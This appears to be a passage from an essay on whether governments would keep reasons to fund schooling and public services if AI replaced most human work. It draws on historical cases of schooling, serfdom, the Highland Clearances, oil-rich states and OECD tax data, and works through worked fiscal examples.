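Ova goes further and argues that elites redistribute exactly as much as the threat of revolution requires. Ova's own figures make this hard to believe. Before taxes and benefits, income inequality was about the same in the United States, Britain and Finland in 2019, with Gini coefficients between 0.505 and 0.512. (The coefficient is zero if everyone has the same income and one if a single person has all the income.) After taxes and benefits, the coefficient was 0.395 in the United States and 0.273 in Finland. Rich Finns are unlikely to be in much greater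 danger of revolution than rich Americans, so something else must explain most of the difference.

### Churches, reformers and politicians

Protestant reformers wanted believers to read the Bible, and this spread literacy long before factories needed many literate workers. Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann found higher literacy in the Protestant counties of 19th-century Prussia. They used each county's distance from Wittenberg, where Luther taught, to separate the effect of religion from that of local wealth. Galor and Moav accept that religion, national unity, social control and military efficiency drove schooling in Prussia, France, Sweden and the Netherlands before industry did. They cite an estimate that Swedes before 1850 were better educated than their country's stage of development would predict.

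Moral conviction is harder to test, because humane ideas often spread at the same time as the interests that benefited from them. The Prussian data use the share of estates that commoners had bought as the measure of Enlightenment influence, and this share explains almost nothing. But it is a crude measure of anyone's beliefs, and it cannot capture ideas that had already influenced national law.

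Politicians also extended the vote and built public services to win elections. Lizzeri and Persico argue that when only a few people can vote, politicians win them over with private favours, which benefit nobody else. As the electorate grows, favours become too expensive, and public services such as clean water become a better way to attract support. Many people who already had the vote could therefore gain from extending it to others.

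Serôdio (2022) applies a related idea to the votes of British MPs on the franchise between 1830 and 1918. Liberal politicians had more reason to extend the vote because they expected the new voters to support them. Serôdio also argues that high inequality makes politicians reluctant to widen the franchise, because it is harder to please old and new voters with the same policies. If AI made incomes much more unequal, countries without full voting rights might become less likely to grant them. Where adults can already vote, a government would have to take that right away, which is usually much harder than refusing to grant it.

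Local voters in the United States expanded schooling without relying on industrialists. Galor and Moav concede that American employers had little reason to pay for a county's schools, since its educated workers could move to the next county. Communities paid anyway, and enrolment in public secondary schools grew seventyfold between 1870 and 1950. But parents supported schools partly because they expected their children to get better-paid jobs. If schooling no longer led to better jobs, some parents would vote for lower taxes instead.

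### Schools that taught obedience

Agustina Paglayan, a political scientist, assembled data on 109 countries over two centuries and found that state-controlled primary schooling typically appeared almost a century before democracy. In three quarters of the countries that became democratic, most children already had access to primary school before the transition. Democracy expanded schooling where most children had been left out, but such cases were rare, so on average it had little or no effect on enrolment.

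That agrees with Galor and Moav's timing but suggests a different motive. In a later study, Paglayan found that primary schooling in Europe and Latin America tended to expand after civil wars. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the central government built schools in the provinces that had rebelled. Paglayan concludes that it did this to teach obedience and respect for authority, not as a concession to the rebels.

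This weakens the case that mass schooling came from a need for skilled labour. It also complicates the word "investment", because a ruler who builds schools to prevent the next rebellion wants every child to attend but doesn't particularly want them to learn chemistry or think for themselves. Frederick II of Prussia said in 1779 that if peasants learned too much they would "run off to the cities to become secretaries".

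Labour-replacing AI wouldn't remove this motive. People without jobs can still rebel, and a government might worry more about them if they had nothing to do all day. But it could decide that AI surveillance or automated police would keep order more cheaply than teachers.

### When needing workers leads to serfdom

A state or landlord who needs people's labour can pay for it or force them to provide it. In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar argued that serfdom and slavery tend to appear where land is plentiful and workers are scarce. Peasants who can find free land will not work for a wage that leaves a landowner much profit. Landowners therefore ask the state to tie the peasants to their estates, as Russia's rulers did in the 16th and 17th centuries.

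Yet serfdom in western Europe declined after the Black Death made workers scarce. In 2011 Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky explained how scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion. It makes each worker's output more valuable, which gives landlords more reason to use force, but it can also give workers better places to escape to, which makes force less effective.

Suppose a farmhand produces grain worth $100 a month and a landlord can hire him for $30. Forcing him to work would cost $35 ($10 for food and $25 for guards), so the landlord pays the wage. If labour becomes scarce and the wage rises to $60, force is cheaper by $25. But if nearby towns also start to shelter runaways, guards might cost $60, raising the total cost of force to $70, and the landlord is better off paying the wage.

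Ashraf and colleagues list several historical cases of labour coercion. When Denmark brought back a form of serfdom in the 18th century, farmhands could no longer move freely and their wages fell sharply. In 19th-century industrial Britain, employers made more use of coercive labour laws when the labour market was tight. On Caribbean sugar plantations, coercion declined as planters lost the power to keep workers from better alternatives.

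Formal democracy doesn't always prevent coercion. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model (*Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*, 2006), landowners who have lost political power to voters can respond by spending more on lobbying or paramilitary forces, and so keep repressing their workers.

Usefulness alone therefore never protected people. They also needed somewhere else to go, or work they couldn't be forced to do well. *A Theory of Equality Before the Law* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) describes a society in which elites control violence and get more effort out of people by using punishment as well as ordinary cooperation. The Prussian case differs because running a mill or workshop properly required care.

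This history supports Laine's suggestion that people without economic value would at least not be worth exploiting. But landlords could also harm people in ways other than coercion, and a landlord who wanted the people gone had no use for coercion.

### When sheep paid more than tenants

From the late 18th century, landlords in the Scottish Highlands found that sheep farmers could pay much higher rents than their small tenants. The landlords evicted the tenants in what became known as the Highland Clearances. On the Sutherland estate alone, the owners moved thousands of people from the inland valleys between about 1807 and 1821, many of them to small plots on the coast.

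Landlords on the western coasts and islands needed workers to gather and burn kelp, a seaweed that supplied alkali for making glass and soap. When many tenants wanted to emigrate, landlords backed a law of 1803 that was officially meant to protect passengers but made the voyage to North America much more expensive. After the Napoleonic Wars, cheaper sources of alkali ruined the kelp trade. By the middle of the century, after the potato crop had also failed, some landlords were paying their tenants' fares to leave and evicting those who refused.

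Highland landlords tried to keep their tenants while they needed them and to get rid of them once they didn't. This is one of the clearest cases of people losing their economic value to those with power over them, and it supports the argument about incentives quite well. But it differs in important ways from the situation of a state whose people are no longer needed for work. The landlords were private owners, and a government can't easily send its population abroad. The tenants also occupied land that sheep could use. People without jobs in an automated economy would be in a similar position only if data centres, solar farms or other new uses of land competed with them for space.

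The Highlanders were in one respect better off than workers might be after labour-replacing AI, because factories in Glasgow and farms in Canada still needed their labour.

The tenants who remained eventually won protection. In the 1880s they withheld rents and occupied land, and many gained the vote in the reform of 1884. They elected several MPs of their own the following year, and in 1886 Parliament gave them secure tenure and a way to obtain fair rents, decades too late for most of the families that landlords had evicted. The tenants succeeded through protest and votes, not because their labour had become valuable again, and they did so in a country where a much larger working population had already forced its way into politics.

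### What a treasury earns from a pupil

Modern governments often defend education spending as an investment, and a simple calculation shows how much that defence depends on wages. Suppose a state spends $100,000 on a child's schooling, which raises the child's later earnings by $20,000 a year for 40 years. If the state taxes the extra earnings at 30%, it receives $6,000 a year. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so the treasury discounts it at 3% a year:

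$$0.3\times 20{,}000\times\frac{1-1.03^{-40}}{0.03}\approx 139{,}000$$

The treasury gets back $139,000 for the $100,000 it spends on schooling. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $2,000 a year, the treasury gets back about $14,000 and loses $86,000. It breaks even when schooling raises earnings by about $14,400 a year.

The investment is less attractive than this because the state starts paying for a child's schooling years before that child starts earning. If earnings start ten years after the average dollar of spending, the original return falls from $139,000 to $103,000, and the state barely recovers its money.

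If we count the pupil's own gain, the full $20,000 a year in the original case is worth about $462,000 today, so a government that cared about its citizens' incomes would want to pay for the schooling even if the treasury lost money on it. With a gain of $2,000 a year, the total is only about $46,000, and even a benevolent government that considered only earnings would stop paying.

A state can lose its incentive to invest in schooling before wages fall, because it expects them to fall. Suppose the treasury believes that schooling will raise a graduate's earnings by $20,000 a year for the next ten years and by only $2,000 a year for the 30 years after that. It would expect to get back about $60,000, well below the cost, even though current graduates still earn the full premium. A finance ministry that took forecasts of labour-replacing AI seriously could conclude that schools no longer paid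 for themselves while official wage statistics still looked normal.

Few governments have decided on schools by calculating the economic return from skilled workers. When Prussia first made schooling compulsory, its economy had little use for most pupils' reading, so a treasury seeking that return would have had little reason to fund schools. Such a calculation shows only how much one of the reasons for schooling would weaken if AI replaced human work.

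### Which reasons would survive?

Von Knebel reviews the main explanations for the rise and survival of democracy and considers whether large-scale automation would weaken each one. The review is about political rights rather than schooling, but the two share several causes.

The value of an educated workforce is likely to fall. Von Knebel notes that talented people are still a bottleneck in AI development, and countries compete hard for them. But a state could meet that need by educating a few thousand specialists very well, and it would have no economic reason to educate everyone else.

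Mass armies would lose most of their remaining importance as drones and other weapons replaced soldiers. Governments might still need citizens' taxes to pay for wars, which would leave citizens some bargaining power as long as they had incomes to tax.

AI could make fear of revolt a weaker or a stronger reason for states to invest in their people. Surveillance and better weapons would help governments suppress unrest, but von Knebel mentions predictions that autonomous weapons will spread to groups outside government. If that happened, rulers might have more reason to keep people content, although they would also face far more dangerous terrorists.

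Automation could also remove some advantages that democracies have had over dictatorships. Soviet planners never managed to process enough information to run their economy well. Von Knebel thinks AI might let a future dictatorship do so, and that democracy's advantage in handling information is the one most likely to disappear. But a dictator's officials may also lie about what is happening, and a faster computer can't correct figures that everyone has an interest in falsifying.

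The review's conclusion is gloomy partly because von Knebel gives special attention to causes of democracy that automation is likely to affect. The review mostly leaves out other influences, such as a country's past experience of political pluralism. It also gives little attention to moral conviction and competition for votes as reasons for democracy to survive, though neither depends directly on people's work.

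Adding the missing reasons changes the picture for schools. It also shows that the surviving reasons would not all support the same kind of schooling:

| Reason for schooling | If AI did most paid work | Schooling it would still support |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled workers | Mostly disappears | Advanced training for a small number of specialists |
| Mass armies | Mostly disappears | Technical training for a small force |
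| Fear of revolt | Uncertain | Perhaps none, since cash might calm people more quickly |
| Teaching obedience | Survives unless machines keep order more cheaply | Discipline, loyalty and basic literacy |
| Competition for votes | Survives while elections are fair | Whatever parents and other voters want |
| Moral or religious conviction | Survives while people hold it | Reading, culture, faith or personal development |

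The strong claim, that states would have no incentive left to invest in people, is wrong about schooling in a functioning democracy, because parents could vote out a government that closed the schools. The modest claim, that the incentive would weaken, is much more plausible. Industry and the army have been powerful supporters of mass education in many countries, and parents would lose their support.

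Governments would have to justify spending on schools differently. An education minister can now tell the finance ministry that a pupil who costs $100,000 will bring in $139,000. With the smaller gain in earnings from schooling, the minister would be asking for a net $86,000 per child, in competition with hospitals and pensions, and would need a source of revenue other than the pupils' future wages. Voters might well agree, as they already do to spending on pensioners. A dictatorship that had no use for workers or soldiers would need an ideological reason to fund schools, or the hope that they would keep its subjects quiet.

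## What do oil-rich states show about governments that need few workers?

Every government so far has needed its people's work, but some oil exporters hardly need their people's taxes. Oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's state revenue, according to Drago and Laine. They modelled their argument about AI on countries like this, and they expect a government that relies on payments from AI companies to have even less reason to look after its people.

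### Revenue without taxpayers

If a barrel of oil costs $10 to produce and sells for $70, the owner gets $60 for owning something scarce. Economists call such income a rent, which gives the rentier state its name. Hussein Mahdavy applied the idea to Iran in 1970, and it spread in the late 1980s, after oil had made many governments much richer.

In the earlier schooling example, the treasury recovered its money by taxing the pupil's extra earnings. If oil revenue lets the government abolish income tax, the treasury recovers nothing, even though schooling still makes the pupil more productive. Drago and Laine argue that such a state pays for whatever moves the oil to the ports and has no financial reason to pay for more. Labour-replacing AI would also take away most of the pupil's extra earnings.

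The founders of rentier-state theory, however, expected oil-rich rulers to keep their people quiet with generous public services rather than neglect them, as Eibl and Hertog (2023) explain in *From Rents to Welfare*. The prediction of neglect comes from mathematical models of politics, in which a ruler with oil gains little from a productive population and has reason to fear an educated one. Both schools expect ordinary people to have little say in government, but they disagree about whether those people will have good public services, such as hospitals.

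### Does oil keep dictators in power?

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. The usual explanation is that a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low, which weakens demands for accountability, and can buy support with jobs and contracts.

The causation could also run the other way, with bad government making a country dependent on oil. Suppose two countries each export $1 billion of oil. One also exports $19 billion of other goods, so oil makes up 5% of its exports. The other has a predatory government that has ruined every other industry, so oil makes up nearly all of its exports.

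Haber and Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by following countries over time, using data going back to 1800, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They examined 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Higher resource income was associated with less democracy in eight of them and more democracy in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also found no sign of a resource curse in a broader analysis of 163 countries.

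In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and argued that the curse began only around 1980. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil outside the West. Governments then renegotiated their contracts or seized the companies' assets. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

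Their simplest evidence is the yearly chance of a transition to democracy, which they calculated with two definitions of an oil producer:

| Period | Less than $100 of oil per person | More than $100 | Less than $500 | More than $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 3.51% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, a dictatorship with less than $500 of oil per person would have had a 54% chance of becoming democratic during those 22 years, compared with 15% for one that was a major oil producer.

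Andersen and Ross also criticise the country-by-country part of Haber and Menaldo's study for following oil states without comparing them with countries that had no oil. Many oil states became slightly more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil moved much further, so oil may have slowed the oil states' progress. Haber and Menaldo also compared oil states with their neighbours, and the criticism doesn't apply to that part. When Andersen and Ross repeated that comparison and allowed oil's effect to change after 1980, the change was negative in all four tests and statistically significant in three.

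The pattern after 1980 is fairly convincing, but its cause is less certain. Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change. In their main models, oil's harmful effect is statistically significant only if they date the change to 1982 or later, although nationalisations peaked between 1973 and 1976. Democracy also spread through Latin America and eastern Europe after 1980, while many of the largest oil producers were in the Middle East, so the pattern may partly reflect regional differences rather than oil. Andersen and Ross adjust for regional trends, which should deal with part of this problem.

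The effect is also modest. They estimate that oil explains about 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores within authoritarian producers after 1984. That supports the view that money from outside the tax system helps dictators survive, but other influences matter far more. The estimate provides little evidence about existing democracies, where other studies find that oil has no effect on average.

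### Norway, Congo and the problem of comparison

Norway became independent in 1905 and had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years when it found large amounts of oil. Steinar Holden, an economist who advised its finance ministry, notes that it already had a capable, largely uncorrupt civil service, working courts and an active press. The state saved much of its oil income in a fund that Drago and Laine valued at over $1.7 trillion in April 2025, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. The fund was worth about $2 trillion by that September.

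Drago and Laine contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals. Almost three quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But Norway's government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Congo's about a third from mining, by Drago and Laine's own figures. If dependence on resource revenue were the main cause of neglect, the two countries should look fairly similar.

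Critics object that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what caused their different outcomes. Congo has suffered long wars and authoritarian rule, and most of its $24 trillion in minerals is still underground, whereas Norway has sold its oil and invested the money. Ross's later work found that oil slowed transitions to democracy but other minerals did not, which makes Congo a doubtful example of the oil curse. Norway gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, so its experience doesn't show what a democracy would do if it no longer needed taxpayers.

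Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared each of 12 developing countries with an artificial twin, a weighted average of countries that had no similar oil shock. They chose the weights so that the twin matched the country's democracy score and other features before the shock. Colombia's twin, for instance, is 88% Spain, with small amounts of Zambia, Tanzania and Nepal. If a country becomes less democratic than its twin after the shock, they attribute the gap to oil.

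Six of the 12 countries were significantly less democratic than their twins in the long run. On a scale from −10 to 10, Cameroon ended up at −4 and its twin at 6. India and Colombia, the only two countries with very high democracy scores beforehand, showed no significant change. Drago and Laine cite this study as evidence that a strong democracy protects a country from the curse.

Two countries are not much evidence for that, and India is a poor example of an oil state. Natural resources brought in only about 2% of its GDP in the years before the shock. India's twin, which consists mostly of Japan and Costa Rica, was also more than five times as rich. Vietnam, one of the six harmed countries, is a doubtful case as well. Masi and Ricciuti date its shock to 1975, the year the communist North won the war, and that victory explains one-party rule much better than oil does.

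Another difference is that the study's main tests start when the rate of new oil discoveries peaks, whereas Drago and Laine say countries became less democratic after discovering oil. Masi and Ricciuti suggest that rulers tighten their control at the peak because less oil remains to be found. AI would not give rulers that motive, since using AI doesn't deplete it.

An earlier study by Kevin Tsui offers some independent support for the idea that democracy is protective. He found that larger oil discoveries slowed the move to democracy in dictatorships but had no such effect in countries that were already democratic.

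### The missing money in Brazil's oil towns

Elections don't guarantee that voters will benefit from a windfall. *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2009) compares local areas within Brazil, which avoids many of the problems of comparing countries. Brazilian law gives towns a share of the royalties from offshore oil, based partly on where their boundaries would run if extended out to sea. A town can therefore receive large royalties from a drilling platform that employs few of its residents. In the 25 areas with the most oil per person, royalties supplied about 30% of local government revenue in 2000.

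Offshore oil had almost no effect on the rest of the local economy, so comparing towns with more and less of it comes close to a test of what a government does with money its residents didn't earn. Towns with more oil reported spending more on housing, education, health and transport. But surveys found much less improvement in those services than the spending should have bought, and household incomes hardly rose. Caselli and Michaels call the gap between the reported spending and the improvements "missing money".

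There are some clues to where the oil money went. Municipal employees in oil-rich towns lived in larger houses, but other residents did not. Towns with very high oil output had more federal police operations and more news stories that mentioned both corruption and the mayor. A survey in the largest oil-producing town found that many residents had little idea how much money their local government received, so they could hardly punish a mayor for wasting it.

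This is strong evidence that elected officials can keep a windfall from voters, but it doesn't show that they usually will. Caselli and Michaels cite another Brazilian study, in which extra federal transfers raised towns' education spending and improved schooling. In Richland Parish, school employees could see from their bonuses whether the money had arrived.

### Why Oman built clinics

Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and autocrats ruled both. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, still worse than the average for sub-Saharan Africa. (Eibl and Hertog call the Omani figure child mortality and the Guinean one infant mortality. If those labels are right, the gap is even wider, because infant mortality leaves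 out children who die after their first birthday.)

The comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea is uneven because Oman had about 25 more years to build hospitals with oil money. Its oil revenue began in the late 1960s, while Equatorial Guinea's boom started only in the mid-1990s.

Oman's own history is better evidence because its government changed course within a few years. Sultan Said had oil income but refused to spend much of it on his people. In his 1968 budget, he allocated 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

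By then a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar had become a Marxist movement that wanted to take over the whole country. A second movement began to organise young people in the north. In July 1970, after it attacked the armed forces there, Qaboos overthrew his father, the sultan, with British support. Qaboos and the British both believed that development would prevent a revolution. Government spending more than doubled by 1971, and the number of schools rose from three in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Qaboos also kept spending heavily on the army, and by 1976 his government had defeated the rebels.

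Eibl and Hertog used this case to develop a theory that explains both Oman and Equatorial Guinea. They expect rulers with oil to enrich themselves and neglect everyone else unless an organised mass movement threatens to take over the central government. Public services can then win back the movement's supporters, and oil money lets the ruler pay for both schools and soldiers. Services work less well against separatists, who want their own state.

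Eibl and Hertog tested this with data on countries around the world from 1950 onwards. In oil-rich countries that faced a threat to the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the following 15 years than in comparable oil states that didn't. Access to health care and education also became more equal. They found no consistent improvement in oil-poor countries or in those facing separatists. The effect appeared after left-wing movements but not after religious or fascist ones, although there were few of the latter. It also didn't appear when they replaced oil income with income from other minerals or foreign aid.

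Rulers usually increased repression as well, so people who frightened their government into building schools did not gain political freedom. The evidence that fear made these rulers more generous is fairly good, and the British records from Oman show the reasoning directly. But Eibl and Hertog did not test whether oil-rich rulers who face no threat provide less welfare than rulers without oil. Their claim that neglect is the default, which Drago and Laine quote, is therefore an assumption of the theory rather than a finding.

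Most studies of average effects find worse health and education in resource-rich countries. Eibl and Hertog warn that many of these studies compare oil states with the wrong countries. For example, a country might have an income of $20,000 per person, $15,000 of it from oil. Its schools will probably look bad next to those of other countries at $20,000, but without oil it might have had an income of $5,000 per person and even worse schools. A few studies that avoid this mistake find that resources improve health and education on average.

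Drago and Laine doubt that people could rely on the threat of revolt to keep their government paying them. They argue that a government could stop paying once the danger had passed, and that AI surveillance and drones could prevent revolts altogether. Oman does not fit the first objection well. Its left-wing movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the government has kept public services generous ever since. Eibl and Hertog think this is common because cutting a popular service would give opponents a cause to rally around. The second objection is stronger, because a government whose machines could suppress any protest could cut services without fearing that reaction.

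### How closely would AI resemble oil?

Oil revenue replaces taxpayers, but a state still needs people to run and defend it. Sultan Said lost power because his son and the British turned against him, and every ruler who depends on human soldiers risks a similar betrayal. Labour-replacing AI could take over the work of soldiers, police and tax officials. A ruler would then have fewer people to keep loyal, which is the best reason to think the intelligence curse could be worse than the resource curse.

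Oil also runs out or loses value, which gives rulers a reason to prepare their people for other work. Drago and Laine note that Saudi Arabia has tried to reform its treatment of women while moving its economy away from oil. They expect AI to put no such pressure on governments.

That is true of AI as a technology, but not of the equipment it runs on. Oil can stay in the ground for later use, whereas AI chips soon lose their value. A state that relied on AI for its income would depend on a few foreign companies for chips unless it could make its own. Those companies would have leverage over the government that most of its citizens would lack.

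Competition could also weaken the comparison with oil by shrinking the profits from AI. Oil exporters raised their revenue in the 1970s partly by colluding through OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. If ten companies sold equally good AI, each would have to cut its price towards the cost of running it. Customers would then get much of the benefit, and governments would have less profit to tax. But people with no income would gain little from the lower prices.

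So far, private companies have built the leading AI systems and kept most of the income. In that respect, AI today looks more like oil in the 1960s than oil after nationalisation. If Andersen and Ross are right, a dictator would gain the full political benefit of AI only after the state had captured most of its profits, through ownership or taxes. But keeping profits in private hands doesn't guarantee that people will be better off; the foreign oil companies of the 1960s didn't share much with the local population.

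A government may also find AI profits harder to capture than oil profits. Oil fields cannot move, so a company that wants the oil must deal with the country that has it. An AI company can choose where to build its next data centre and sell its services across borders. Countries that compete for data centres may give up much of the revenue, as Louisiana did. A country that has no data centres and whose workers have lost their market value could be worse off than a poor oil state, which still has oil to sell.

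Much greater wealth could make rulers more generous. If a state has $8,000 of resource income per person, basic health care and schooling at $2,000 per person take a quarter of it. If AI raised that income to $800,000, the same services would take 0.25%. Even a ruler with little fear of revolt might spend so small a share to prevent unrest. But the income that comes with holding power would also be a hundred times larger, and Masi and Ricciuti cite research suggesting that rulers spend more on staying in office when they have more to gain from it.

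Every oil state also relies on people in other countries, because it sells to economies that still run on human work and usually needs foreign engineers and labourers. If machines did most work everywhere, a government could trade with other automated economies without needing workers at home or abroad. No oil state has been in that position, so evidence from oil states cannot show what would happen.

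The Gulf monarchies show that a government can look after people whose work it hardly needs, and treat them better than the people whose work it relies on. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the private-sector work. Citizens still receive far better benefits and legal protection, because they belong to the political community and their discontent could threaten the ruling families. Migrants who complain risk deportation.

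The oil evidence gives little support to the claim that governments would have no reason to care for people. It better supports the claim that rulers with their own income can more easily resist demands to share power, even when they provide good clinics. A dictatorship that took over its country's AI companies would repeat the oil nationalisations of the 1970s. A democracy that did the same would have a better chance of following Norway, but Norway had more than sixty years of democratic government before the oil money arrived.

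## What would governments live on if wages shrank?

Most rich countries have no oil to pay for their schools and hospitals. They live on taxes, and wages supply more of the money than anything else does. The latest full breakdown, in the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), covers 2023 and the organisation's 38 members, most of them rich:

| Share of tax revenue, 2023 | OECD average | United States | Germany | Chile |
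|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 23.7% | 40.0% | 26.4% | 9.3% |
| Social security contributions | 25.5% | 23.5% | 38.4% | 5.6% |
| Taxes on goods and services | 31.3% | 16.6% | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| Company income tax | 11.9% | 8.6% | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| Property taxes | 5.1% | 11.3% | 2.5% | 6.5% |

Personal income tax also falls on pensions, dividends and the self-employed. A companion chapter, *Disentangling personal income tax revenue in OECD countries* (OECD, 2025), separates these sources for 29 countries. On average, the tax raised 8.6% of GDP, of which 6.0 percentage points came from employees' wages and 0.5 from individuals' capital income. If the same proportion holds for the OECD average in the table, income tax on wages supplies about 17% of all revenue. Adding social security contributions and payroll taxes brings the total to roughly 43%, though the true figure is probably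 a little lower because the self-employed pay some of those contributions. Much of the tax on goods and services also comes out of wages, since wages are the money most people spend.

Governments' dependence on taxing wages has so far shown no sign of declining. Between 2011 and 2023, income tax on wages grew as a share of GDP in 18 of the 29 countries. Total tax revenue reached a record 34.1% of GDP in 2024, which the OECD (2025) attributed to taxes on labour. By 2025, taxes and contributions made up 35.1% of the cost of employing an average single worker, the highest share since 2016, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026).

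Some governments rely much less on taxing wages. In Latin America and the Caribbean, taxes on goods and services brought in 49.2% of revenue in 2024 and personal income tax only 9.6%, RegFollower reports. But shoppers in Chile, for example, still mostly earn their money by working, so even these governments depend on wages indirectly. Company tax has also become a larger source of revenue, rising from 12.3% of the total in 2000 to 17.3% in 2023 across 135 countries and territories (Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026)).

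### The same tax rates with a smaller labour share

Suppose an economy produces 100 and the government takes 30% of labour income and 15% of capital income. A lower rate on capital is realistic. *The taxation of labour vs. capital income*, an OECD working paper, finds that people generally pay less tax on dividends and capital gains than on wages, although the gap narrows when company taxes are included.

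| | Tax from labour | Tax from capital | Revenue | Part from labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 100, labour share 55% | 16.5 | 6.75 | 23.25 | 71% |
| Output 100, labour share 20% | 6 | 12 | 18 | 33% |
| Output 200, labour share 20% | 12 | 24 | 36 | 33% |

If the labour share falls to 20% and tax rates stay the same, tax revenue drops by more than a fifth. Output would have to grow by 29% to make up the loss. If output doubles, tax revenue is 55% higher than at the start, but workers pay only a third of the total.

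The government could also restore the original revenue without any growth by raising its tax on capital to about 21.6%. Workers would then supply 26% of that revenue, so the state would depend on them even less. Workers can therefore lose whatever leverage their taxes gave them even when the government has enough money.

Higher taxes on wages would not help much. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a tax on labour can raise, in a formula that *Position* reproduces. With *s* for the labour share, it is

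$$\frac{\text{labour tax revenue}}{\text{GDP}}\le\frac{s}{1+\varepsilon s}$$

Here *ε* measures how strongly the taxable labour base shrinks as the tax rises. If *ε* is 0.5, the ceiling is 43% of GDP at a labour share of 55%, 18% at a labour share of 20%, and less than 5% at a labour share of 5%. Governments in rich countries now collect about 34% of GDP from all taxes.

### Why growth may not balance the budget

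Governments that collect more revenue also face higher wage bills, because teachers and nurses expect their pay to keep up with everyone else's. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) model both effects for the European Union in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*. Labour receives 78% of the value that public services produce, but only 46% in the rest of the economy. When automation raises productivity and wages in private firms, hospitals have to raise pay too, and they have fewer tasks they can automate.

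The change in the deficit, as a share of the economy's output, is

$$\Delta b=(1+\tau_c)\,\Delta s_E-(\tau_L-\tau_K)\,\Delta s_L$$

where *s_E* is the share of output that goes on public services, *s_L* is the labour share, and the *τ*s are the tax rates on consumption, labour and capital. For the EU as a whole, Bastani and colleagues put the rate on labour at 37.0% and the rate on capital at 19.6%. Every percentage point of income that moves from workers to owners therefore costs the treasury about 0.17 points of revenue.

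In the main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in private firms and 2.5% in public services, and output grows by 12%. If public services expand in line with what people want, the deficit rises by 0.87% of output. Almost all of that comes from the tax base, because the labour share falls by about 4.5 points, and 4.5 × 0.174 is roughly 0.79. The rising relative cost of nurses and teachers adds less than 0.1 points.

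In the model, automating hospitals and schools faster, at the same pace as private firms, raises the deficit slightly, to 0.92% of output. The machines replace wages that the government used to tax, and the savings go into more treatment and teaching instead of reducing the deficit.

If the government freezes the quantity of public services, the deficit instead shrinks by 1.54% of output, but people have the same number of school places and operations as before in an economy 14% larger. In this scenario, Europe could expand public services by 7.3% without widening the deficit, which is less than the 11.3% its citizens would demand.

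The model is a careful analysis of a small change, but it can't be applied to much larger ones. In it, everyone stays employed, transfers such as pensions grow as fast as the economy, and wages rise in the main scenario. If governments tied transfers to prices or wages instead, the savings would more than cover the extra deficit, at the expense of pensioners. If the labour share fell to zero and tax rates stayed the same, it would cost governments about 9% of output, or half of what the EU spends on public services. But machines would then also be doing work such as nursing, and nobody knows what that would cost.

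If foreigners supply the extra machines, the deficit rises even when public services stay fixed, because income that leaves the country escapes the consumption tax and may escape the capital tax. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that it makes no difference to a country's residents whether the missing income goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems. Foreign ownership is the relevant case for most countries, since they own few data centres and no leading AI company.

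### Taxpayers who can leave

A ruler who wants to tax people who can move their money has a reason to ask what they want in return. Bates and Lien (1985) modelled such bargains in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, with the rise of western Europe's parliaments in mind. In the model, governments defer to taxpayers on policy to make them more willing to pay, and taxpayers with more mobile assets tend to get better terms.

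Suppose a merchant can move abroad at a cost of 10 and would pay no tax there. If the king demands 30 in tax, the merchant will leave unless the king offers him something worth at least 20, such as a veto over expensive wars. The king makes no such offer to a farmer who would lose everything by leaving.

The theory linking taxation to representation predicts a say for those whose money the state has trouble collecting, and they may be very few, though people often cite the link as a reason why democracy needs taxpayers. Bates and Lien wrote that particular parts of the private sector can gain control over public policy in this way, and that their analysis bears on the limitations of democracy as well as its origins.

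In the example with an output of 100 and a labour share of 20%, suppose the country has ten million workers and ten equally large companies own all the capital. Each company pays 1.2 in tax, as much as two million workers combined. Two million people would find it very hard to organise a tax strike, especially where employers deduct the tax before paying them, but a company could deprive the government of future revenue just by building its next data centre abroad.

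The history behind the theory is disputed. In *Taxing the rich leads to representative government*, Boucoyannis argues that England developed representative government because its kings taxed the rich and powerful so heavily. A brief from the Scholars Strategy Network makes a similar case. Once the crown had drawn English magnates into national finances, they had a reason to want a parliament that could monitor those finances. In countries such as Greece, by contrast, the state is too weak to make the affluent pay, so they can remain indifferent to the public good.

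On this view, the danger is less that a few companies would pay most of the tax than that they could avoid it. If the state were strong enough to tax them, they would have a stake in good government. But it's hard to see why they would use their influence on behalf of people who paid little tax, given that the magnates didn't bargain for their ploughmen.

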